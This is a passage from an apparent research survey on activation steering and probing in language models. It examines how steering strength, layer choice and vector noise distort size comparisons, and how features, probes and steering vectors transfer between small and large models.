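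*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push to each token's own activation instead of an average. With either scaling, a given α makes the push the same fraction of the activation in every layer and model.

Researchers who use a shared scale still have to try a range of strengths in each model to find one that works. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a model that handles images and text, activations averaged 244 to 391 in length and the directions 33 to 59. A relative strength of 1 would have been roughly seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the researchers expected it to produce degenerate text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which a weak push leaves behaviour unchanged and a strong one degrades the output.

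### The same concepts from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Uneven steering strength can create a false effect of model size. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found this with concepts such as Paris and Einstein. They first added raw difference-of-means directions to five Qwen3 models, with the same coefficient and relative depth in each. The probability of the target word rose more in each larger model, as if the ability emerged with size. But the steering was not equally strong in each model, because the raw directions ranged from 12% to 27% of the activations' length, with no clear relation to model size.

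They then set every push to a fraction of the activation's length. For each model, they used some of the 24 concepts to choose the layer and strength, then tested those settings on others. The effect in the table is how much steering raised the log-probability of words for the target (such as "Eiffel") relative to words for a paired control (such as Tokyo). A concept passed if its own direction favoured it, the control's direction reversed the effect, and random directions did not produce the effect.

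| Model | Average effect | Concepts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.2 | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.9 | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 79% |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.1 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.0 | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.1 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0 | 83% |

Neither family shows concepts becoming steerable as models grow from 3 or 4 billion parameters to 8 billion. Across the Qwen3 models, the steering effect grew by an estimated 0.31 with each doubling in size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73). That interval accounts for variation between concepts but not between models, which differ from one another by far more than any trend with size.

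The false rise came from several choices together. When Wu, Zhao and Chen kept the comparison with control words but went back to raw units and a fixed layer, the trend was no longer significant. A fixed layer and strength can also make steering appear to get worse with size. When every push was applied two thirds of the way through the model and was as long as the activation itself, the pass rates for the Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, which looks like a collapse above 1.7 billion parameters. All five models did best when pushed about 80% of the way through, the deepest of the three positions searched, so later layers might have worked even better.

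### Reading the answer before the last layer

Some concepts are much easier to steer than others in the same model. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to use the model's output layer to predict which concepts would be easy to steer. This layer normally converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the residual stream has the same width throughout the model, a researcher can also apply the output layer at any earlier depth, a technique called the logit lens.

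Billa used prompts with one correct next token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". For N prompts with correct tokens t_i, the accuracy at layer ℓ is

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{w}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_w = t_i\right],$$

where W_U is the output layer's matrix and Norm is the model's final rescaling step. This measure needs no training. A second measure adds a more flexible probe, a small neural network f that corrects the activation to h + f(h) before the output layer reads it. Billa trained f on 80% of the prompts. The two measures give three cases:

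| Flexible probe | Output layer alone | Interpretation | Prediction for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is absent at this layer | No method will work |
| High | Low | The concept is present but not aligned with the output | Difference-of-means steering fails, though a sparse autoencoder's latent might work |
| High | High | The concept is aligned with the output | Difference-of-means steering works |

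Alignment matters because adding v changes the output scores by roughly W_U v, if we ignore the rescaling and how later layers process v. Adding v therefore raises the probability of "France" only if the score for "France" in W_U v is high. The approximation is best when v is added near the end of the model, where few layers remain.

To test the prediction, Billa wrote 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia", and could test steering on 23 or 24 of them in each model. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the output layer's best accuracy on a concept had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are near zero. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.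 The highest correlation came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the smallest of the five, although Billa links the stronger results to larger models.

### What the flexible probe may add

The case called "present but not aligned" depends on the flexible probe, which may supply some of the answers itself. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, with each method's best layer:

| Type of prompt | Model's own answers | Output layer, best layer | Flexible probe, best layer |
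|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 77.8% | 71.1% | 95.4% |
| Arithmetic | 65.7% | 68.6% | 90.4% |
| Opposites, plurals and tenses | 62.3% | 51.2% | 64.7% |
| Analogies | 71.6% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| Capitals, continents and languages | 60.1% | 28.0% | 100.0% |

On capitals, continents and languages, the probe is always right, while the model gives the expected token 60% of the time. The probe has about 2.4 million parameters and was trained on the correct answers. If an activation only identifies Mexico, and the probe has learned from other prompts to associate Mexico with Spanish, the probe can answer a question that the model can't. A control task with randomly assigned answers, like Hewitt and Liang's, would show how much the probe can learn this way.

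The model may also know more than 60% of the facts. It continued "The capital of England is" with "a city of", which is reasonable but counts as a wrong answer. The gap therefore doesn't show how much knowledge came from the probe.

The label "absent" is no more reliable. Billa writes that the flexible probe scored above 0.7 on all five types of prompt at layer 15, but on two of them its best score at any layer was below 0.65. By the study's threshold of 0.5, those two were not yet detectable at layer 15. In some of the cases Nadaf studied, steering produced the right answer even though no probe could detect it beforehand, so a low probe score doesn't prove that steering will fail.

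### More concepts in larger Pythia models

Billa also compared five Pythia models on 23 of the two-answer concepts. Billa calls a concept "steerable" if the output layer can decode it from at least one layer with accuracy above 0.1, whether or not steering works.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Steerable" concepts, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average best accuracy of the output layer | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
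| Average rise in the target's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The count rises from 5 to 9 and levels off after 2.8 billion parameters. The output layer's accuracy rises more smoothly, so the exact counts depend on the cut-off. The actual effect of steering doesn't rise steadily with model size, and the 410-million-parameter model did as well as the 6.9-billion one. Billa added each direction at its natural length, so the relative strength may also have varied between models.

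These results suggest that, up to about 3 billion parameters, larger models represent more concepts in a form the output layer can use. They show no further gain between 3 and 7 billion.

### Do larger models move less?

Two studies of larger models seem to show the opposite. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that steering had less effect on refusals as model size increased from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters.

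Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Positive steering coefficients helped up to about +2 in the smaller model and about +6 in the larger one. The greatest effect was the same in both, but at a low fixed coefficient the larger model would look harder to steer.

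Neither study scaled the steering vector to the length of the activations. The 70-billion-parameter model may be harder to steer, or it may have longer activations, so that a coefficient of 1 changes them proportionally less. Wu, Zhao and Chen warn that raw coefficients can make steering appear to weaken with model size as easily as they can make it appear to strengthen.

Hao and colleagues' claim that larger models withstand steering better has the same problem. The larger model's text stayed coherent at higher coefficients, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 8.4% with a coefficient of +2 and vectors made from 89 examples. The smaller model's score rose by 3.7% under the same conditions.

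A larger model could have more steerable concepts and still shift its answers less at a given coefficient. Suppose a small model has five steerable concepts, and a coefficient of 1 shifts its answers by 10 percentage points on each. A larger model might have nine but need a coefficient of 2.5 for the same shift. The larger model would then look more steerable by Billa's count but less steerable in a test at a coefficient of 1. The size ranges also differ, since Billa's Pythia models stop at 6.9 billion parameters and the Llama comparisons start at 7 billion.

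### Steering and prompting at 2 and 9 billion parameters

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of methods that covers both small and mid-sized models. It tests how well methods detect concepts in text and how well they steer a model's answers towards them. The tests used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, with 500 concepts per task drawn from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

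The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and reported the score on the other half. The table averages scores across the two layers of each model. ReFT-r1 is their own method, which trains one direction for detection and steering together.

| Method | Detection AUROC, 2B | Detection AUROC, 9B | Steering score, 2B | Steering score, 9B |
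|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.959 | 0.918 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.745 | 0.645 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked much better at 9 billion parameters than at 2 billion, while difference-of-means steering worked about equally well at both sizes. Steering may therefore look worse in a larger model only because prompting has improved. The choice of layer affected difference-of-means steering far more than model size did. It scored 0.30 and 0.32 in the two models at the earlier layer tested in each, and 0.18 and 0.16 at the later one.

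Linear probes detected concepts almost perfectly but were nearly useless for steering. A researcher who steered only with a probe's direction could easily conclude that a model lacked a concept the probe had detected.

AxBench can't show whether small models lack rare concepts, because every concept it used came from a latent that a sparse autoencoder had already found. The concept lists for the two models also probably differed.

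### Examples that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average in a model and still fail in many cases. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and attitudes. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across question sets. Several of the metacognition directions in Qwen3 also had the opposite of their intended effect.

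Steering worked better when the averaged differences pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour overlapped little along the vector. If "coffee" covers espresso recipes, café reviews and commodity prices, the differences may point in several directions, and their average may fit none of them well.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above prompting at 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. The model could play Marie Curie when prompted, so it had the necessary knowledge, but the steering vector, added at one layer, didn't bring it out.

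### Why steering can fail in a small model

A failed attempt is weak evidence of a missing feature, because at least four other causes look the same from outside.

No single layer is best for steering every concept. Billa steered Gemma 2 2B from London towards Paris. Steering at layer 13, in the middle of the model, had no effect, but steering at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". An OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Late layers work well for switching between two words, but both Llama studies found that steering broader behaviours such as refusal worked best just before the middle.

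The way a researcher matches layers can reverse a size comparison. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried coefficients up to 20 to find the smallest one at which a latent raised a Gemma 2 model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

| Model and layer | Relative depth | Latents that never reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% |
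| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% |

At layer 20 in both models, the larger one looks easier to steer. At about 85% of the depth, it looks harder.

**The wrong strength.** The same study shows how a weak push can produce a false null result in a small model. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the number of latents that reached the target depended heavily on the largest coefficient tried:

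| Largest coefficient tried | Latents that reached the target, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 62 |
| 5 | 87 |
| 10 | 88 |

A researcher who tested coefficients only up to 1 would have concluded that none of these latents could steer refusals. Even the 46% that failed to raise refusals at layer 36 of the larger model lowered them substantially at a coefficient of −20. Khan and colleagues infer that a coefficient above 20 would have raised refusals, but they didn't test this.

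**A noisy vector.** With few examples, much of a steering vector is an accident of which texts the researcher chose. If v is the true average difference and individual differences vary around it with a total variance of s², then the cosine similarity between v and an estimate from n independent pairs is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/(n\lVert v\rVert^2)}}.$$

When s is three times the length of v, this gives 0.73 for 10 pairs and 0.96 for 100. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those made from 200 to 500 were almost identical. Hao and colleagues saw little improvement beyond about 80 to 100 examples. The number of examples needed depends on the concept, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports clear differences between datasets in how quickly the vector settles. Bas and Novak found that, for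 a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples also tolerated stronger steering.

Probes can detect information that the model doesn't use. Billa's logistic-regression probes separated target from non-target prompts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including the first, yet steering at early layers had no effect. Billa's concept of odd and even numbers failed in a related way. Applying the output layer sometimes recovered the answer, but applying it to the steering direction itself ranked more than 13,000 other tokens above "odd".

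### What to check when steering fails

The cheapest checks come first, and the later ones assume that the earlier ones have passed.

1. **Ask for the concept in a prompt.** If the small model can write about coffee on request, it has some usable knowledge of coffee. Also check the unsteered score, because steering can't add much to an answer that the model already gives nearly every time.
2. **Steer something known to work.** Use the same code to steer the same model with a direction that others have steered successfully. If that fails too, suspect the code or the setup.
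3. **Measure the push.** Calculate η and check how much the next-token probabilities change. If they hardly move, the test was too weak to count as a failure.
4. **Search layers and strengths together.** Try several relative depths, including late ones, and raise the strength until the text breaks down. Choose the best combination on one set of prompts and keep another for the final test.
5. **Check the vector.** Compute it separately from two halves of the examples. If the two versions disagree, collect more examples. If they agree but many individual prompts move the wrong way, split the concept into narrower ones.
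6. **Read the activations.** Apply the output layer and a trained probe at each depth, with a control task for the probe. If the probe succeeds but steering still fails, try a group of latents or copy whole activations from a text about coffee.
7. **Compare with other directions of equal length.** In one Llama model, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an effect of 0.82 for the intended vector and between −0.32 and 0.09 for four others of the same length. If random directions do as well as the coffee direction, the effect comes from the size of the push.
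8. **Compare the models at equal cost.** Find the largest effect in each model that keeps the loss on general tests within the same limit, then confirm it on new data. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj found that only 37.5% of the chosen settings held up on new data with a limit of 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7% at 3 points.

If the small model passes the first three checks and steering with a stable vector still fails at every layer and strength, a missing feature becomes a serious possibility. The researcher can then run the stricter tests for absence, which use matched texts, untrained copies and light fine-tuning.

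## Do features found in a small model carry over to a larger one?

Small models take much less compute to study than large ones, so researchers would like to find a coffee feature in a 2-billion-parameter model and use it in an 8-billion-parameter one. They can't copy the feature's direction directly because the larger model's residual stream is usually wider, and even when the widths are equal, the 50th entry in one model's stream doesn't correspond to the 50th entry in the other's. Researchers can instead match features that both models have already learned, or fit a translation from one model's activations to the other's.

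### Pairing latents that fire together

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different models. To compare two models, they ran the same text through both and recorded how strongly each latent fired on each token. They then paired each latent from the smaller model with the latent from the larger model whose activity correlated with it most. This method works only if both models split text into the same tokens.

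Many of these pairs were uninformative, so Lan and colleagues dropped those whose latents fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, and those whose latents had no word in common among their five most activating tokens. They also removed cases where several latents had the same partner.

Two latents can fire on the same tokens without having similar positions among the other latents, so the next step compares the geometry of the paired directions. If dᵢ is a direction in one model and eᵢ is its partner, representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates

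$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(\lVert d_i - d_j\rVert,\ \lVert e_i - e_j\rVert\big).$$

The score is high if, for example, coffee is close to tea and far from volcanoes in both models. A less strict measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), keeps the main directions of variation in each set and tests how well linear combinations of one set match linear combinations of the other. Rotating either model's directions doesn't change either score.

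These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary:

| Measure | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

The matched directions are clearly related, but the distances between them agree only loosely. Middle layers also matched best between Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M. Lan and colleagues compared groups of latents with a common theme in these two models. In one pair of layers, 24 latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. For 228 latents related to time, the scores were 0.59 and 0.05.

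### Most latents have no partner

These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, typically about a fifth of the total. A pair's removal doesn't show that one model lacks the feature. Even between Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, which have the same number of parameters, only 16% to 34% of pairs passed, depending on the layers compared.

The quality of the SAEs matters a great deal. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs for the Pythia models on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of pairs were usable, compared with 20% to 30% for published SAEs. EleutherAI trained its published SAEs on about 8 billion tokens. Lan and colleagues attribute the drop to their own SAEs. Those for Pythia 70M still explained 70% to 82% of the variance in the activations, so the problem would have been easy to miss from reconstruction scores alone.

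Rare concepts are especially hard to match between models. The Gemma comparison used 22,500 tokens. If a coffee latent fires on average once in 30,000 tokens, it has a 47% chance of never firing in a sample of that size, in which case it can't be matched by correlation. Under the quantization model, rare concepts are also the most likely to need a larger language model.

### Fitting a map between two models

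A researcher can avoid dictionaries altogether by running the same text through both models and fitting a matrix M and an offset b so that

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx M h_{\text{small}} + b.$$

This is an affine map. Unlike the Procrustes alignment that Sawmya and colleagues used, it can stretch the activations as well as rotate them.

The offset b cancels in a difference-of-means direction, so a researcher only needs to multiply a steering vector v by M to carry it to the larger model.

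A probe needs a different rule, because it reads activations instead of adding to them. To use a small model's probe w on a larger model, the researcher first estimates the small model's activations with a map fitted in the opposite direction, h_small ≈ N h_large + c. The probe's reading is then

$$w^\top (N h_{\text{large}} + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_{\text{large}} + \text{constant},$$

so the probe's direction in the larger model is Nᵀw.

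Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both rules on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from different families. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. The models are too similar in size for the results to show much about scale, but they suggest that a concept can be readable through a map even when its steering vector transfers poorly.

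### Steering a larger model with a smaller one's vectors

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) fitted maps between two models on about ten million tokens and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B with vectors from Gemma 2 2B. Steered with a vector for dogs, the larger model continued an unrelated passage by mentioning a dog-catcher and fleas. The paper also compared the larger model's scores on multiple-choice questions when steered with its own vectors and with transferred ones, and the two sets of scores correlated highly on most tasks.

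That correlation is a lenient test, because the same model answers the same questions both times. If neither vector had any effect, the two sets of scores would be identical and the correlation would be perfect. A stricter test would compare how far each vector moved the scores from their unsteered values. Bello and colleagues' formula also adds the offset b to every transferred vector, so part of each vector's effect is the same for every concept.

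Their comparison of the two models' dictionaries is weaker still. They predicted the 16,384 directions in the 2-billion model's dictionary from those in the 9-billion model's, row by row, with a total error of about 114. If every direction has a length of 1, as is usual, predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 128, and predicting from random numbers instead of the larger model's dictionary would give about 113. The result is no better than chance, probably because they didn't pair the two models' latents first. Their own random comparison had a much larger error, but perhaps only because its random numbers were on a larger scale.

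*VERS* (2026) covers a much wider range of sizes. Steering with a direction from Qwen3 1.7B made larger Qwen3 models write shorter reasoning with fewer expressions of doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, though the researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each model. The study also used a tool that describes the small model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description, but it worked less well on larger models. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variance for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 33% to 39% for models with 8 and 30 billion parameters.

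### Which features transfer best?

In *Language models*' residual streams, some kinds of feature transfer more reliably than others. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions at once, with a penalty if one map failed to undo the other. They used the maps to turn a small model's SAE into one for a larger model. The new SAE maps the larger model's activations down, applies the old encoder and decoder, and maps the result back up. Its weights are

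$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}N, \qquad W'_{dec} = M W_{dec}.$$

The transferred SAE did worse than one trained on the larger model. One reason is that its directions can't span more dimensions than the smaller model has, so they leave 1,280 of Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions uncovered. Still, on Pythia 160M, starting training from a transferred SAE cut the computation needed for a good reconstruction by 30% to 50%.

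Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using vectors that change the language a model answers in. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the receiving model's own for some languages but hardly worked for others. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages, as we would expect if the smaller model had learned the rarer ones less well.

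To separate GPT-2 latents that respond to a sentence's structure from those that respond to its meaning, Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, a latent for the last comma in a list fires on every version, while one for food fires only on some. Structural latents mostly transferred fairly well, whereas many latents for meaning transferred very well and many very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. If so, a general coffee feature might carry over even if the larger model's feature for cold-brew coffee had no counterpart in the smaller one.

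*ScopeSAE* (2026) found more features in larger models, across a range from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and interprets this as a real increase in what the models represent. However, two of the method's settings also changed from model to model, which may have affected the counts.

### Could a map from large to small reveal a missing feature?

To find concepts that a small model lacks, it makes sense to start from the larger model. Chen and colleagues measured how well Gemma 2 models predicted text when a map converted one model's activations for use in another. In "2B into 9B", for example, the early layers of the 2-billion-parameter model process the text, the map converts their output, and the later layers of the 9-billion-parameter model predict the next token.

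| Route | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| 2B alone | 2.52 |
| 9B alone | 2.36 |
| 2B into 9B | 3.28 |
| 9B into 2B | 2.73 |
| 2B to 9B and back to 2B | 2.53 |
| 9B to 2B and back to 9B | 2.66 |

The larger model's activations replace the smaller model's fairly well, but the reverse swap does much more damage. We would expect this if the larger model represents most of what the smaller one does, plus things the smaller one doesn't. It could also mean that the larger model's later layers are more sensitive to errors in the map.

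The route in the last row compresses the 9-billion model's activations to the 2-billion model's width of 2,304 and expands them again, without ever running the 2-billion model. Something seems to be lost in the process, but this doesn't show that the smaller model lacks a feature. A concept could also be preserved through both steps even if the smaller model had never learned it.

A better test starts with the small model's own activations. The researcher maps them up to the larger model's space and applies the larger model's coffee probe w:

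$$w^\top(M h_{\text{small}} + b) = (M^\top w)^\top h_{\text{small}} + \text{constant}.$$

If this score separates coffee texts from other texts, coffee is linearly decodable in the small model, because Mᵀw is itself a linear probe. A failure is harder to interpret, because the map may be poor for coffee if coffee was rare in the text used to fit it, or the small model may represent coffee at another layer. For a single concept, training a probe directly on the small model is a stronger test.

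The map is useful because it doesn't need labels. A researcher could map the small model's activations into the larger model's space, run them through the larger model's whole dictionary, and list the latents whose activity the mapped activations fail to predict. Those latents would be candidates for a size threshold, including some that nobody had thought to test, but each would still need its own probe.

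Mapping a steering vector down from the larger model is a weaker test of whether the small model lacks a concept, because the matrix N gives some output for almost any direction, even if the concept is missing. *Can abstract concepts from LLM improve SLM performance?* (2025) reports gains from steering small models with large models' vectors, even when layers are matched only by layer number. Like any steering result, these gains don't show that ordinary text would ever produce those vectors in the small model.

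### Do larger models arrange concepts alike?

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how models represent the similarities among a large number of everyday objects. They gave each model 24 descriptions paired with the matching words, then a new description, such as one of the moon, and recorded the model's activations. For each model, they measured how similar every pair of concepts was, then correlated these similarities with those in Llama 3 70B.

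Among 67 open models, those with more parameters and training data tended to have patterns closer to Llama 3 70B's. This result doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Xu and colleagues combined parameters and training data into one measure of "complexity". Qwen2 0.5B was an exception because it had fairly high complexity but a pattern unlike Llama's.

The models' accuracy at naming the concepts had a correlation of 0.87 with their similarity to Llama 3 70B. Models that named more than 70% correctly had similar patterns to one another, while those below 50% differed in various ways. A small model that handles the relevant concepts well may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a larger one, and its accuracy may predict this better than its parameter count.

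### A direction that flips in larger models

Even when both models have a feature, it may behave differently in the larger one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. In some training prompts, they told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should answer wrongly, so that the probe wouldn't just learn which answer the model was expected to give.

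They then replayed scripted conversations, including one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it talked about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. At different points in the conversation, they measured

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\varphi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \varphi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big],$$

where φ is the probe's score, qᵢ is a question, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are its factual and non-factual answers. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

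In the 27-billion-parameter model, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model also went from getting 78% of the chakra questions right before the conversation to getting none right afterwards. The 12-billion-parameter model showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. A researcher who tested a factuality probe only on the smallest model could wrongly conclude that it would stay reliable throughout a conversation with the larger ones.

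The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions in an empty prompt but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. The conversation about consciousness did not cause this reversal.

Lampinen and colleagues caution that the difference between models may not be due to size itself, because the 4-billion-parameter model is also worse at processing context. If it processes little of the conversation, its representations are unlikely to change much. The 12-billion-parameter model was also trained on three times as much text.

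### When is a small model a good substitute?

A 2-billion-parameter model can answer some questions about an 8-billion-parameter one, but it is a poor guide to others.

| Question about the larger model | Is the small model enough? |
|---|---|
| Does it represent a common concept such as coffee? | Usually, if a well-controlled probe finds the concept in the small model |
| Do the texts and control tasks work as intended? | Mostly, with a short check on the larger model |
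| Does it represent a rare concept that the small model seems to lack? | No, because the larger model may have learned it |
| Which layer and strength are best for steering? | No, because both can change between models |
| Does a probe stay reliable over a long conversation? | No, because the larger model may respond more to context |

The first answer says "usually" because a particular probe can do worse on a larger model, as Manek's evaluation-awareness probe did on Gemma 2.

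Transferring a direction doesn't always save compute either. Hao and colleagues found that about 100 examples were enough for a good steering vector, and running those through the larger model takes little compute. Fitting a map like Bello's requires running about ten million tokens through both models. A map is worth fitting when a researcher wants to transfer many directions, or a tool that takes a lot of compute to build, such as a sparse autoencoder.

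Direct comparisons take much less work with ready-made dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 and the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen3. With Gemma Scope 2, a researcher could take a latent from the 12-billion-parameter model and look for partners in the 27-billion model and the three smaller ones. A latent with a partner at 27 billion but none at 4 billion or below, in any available layer or dictionary width, would be a good candidate for a size threshold.

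The researcher would also need to match two dictionaries trained on the same 12-billion-parameter model, to see how many latents have no match even when the model is the same. The text sample must also be large, because a latent that fires once in 30,000 tokens will fire only about 100 times in 3 million tokens.
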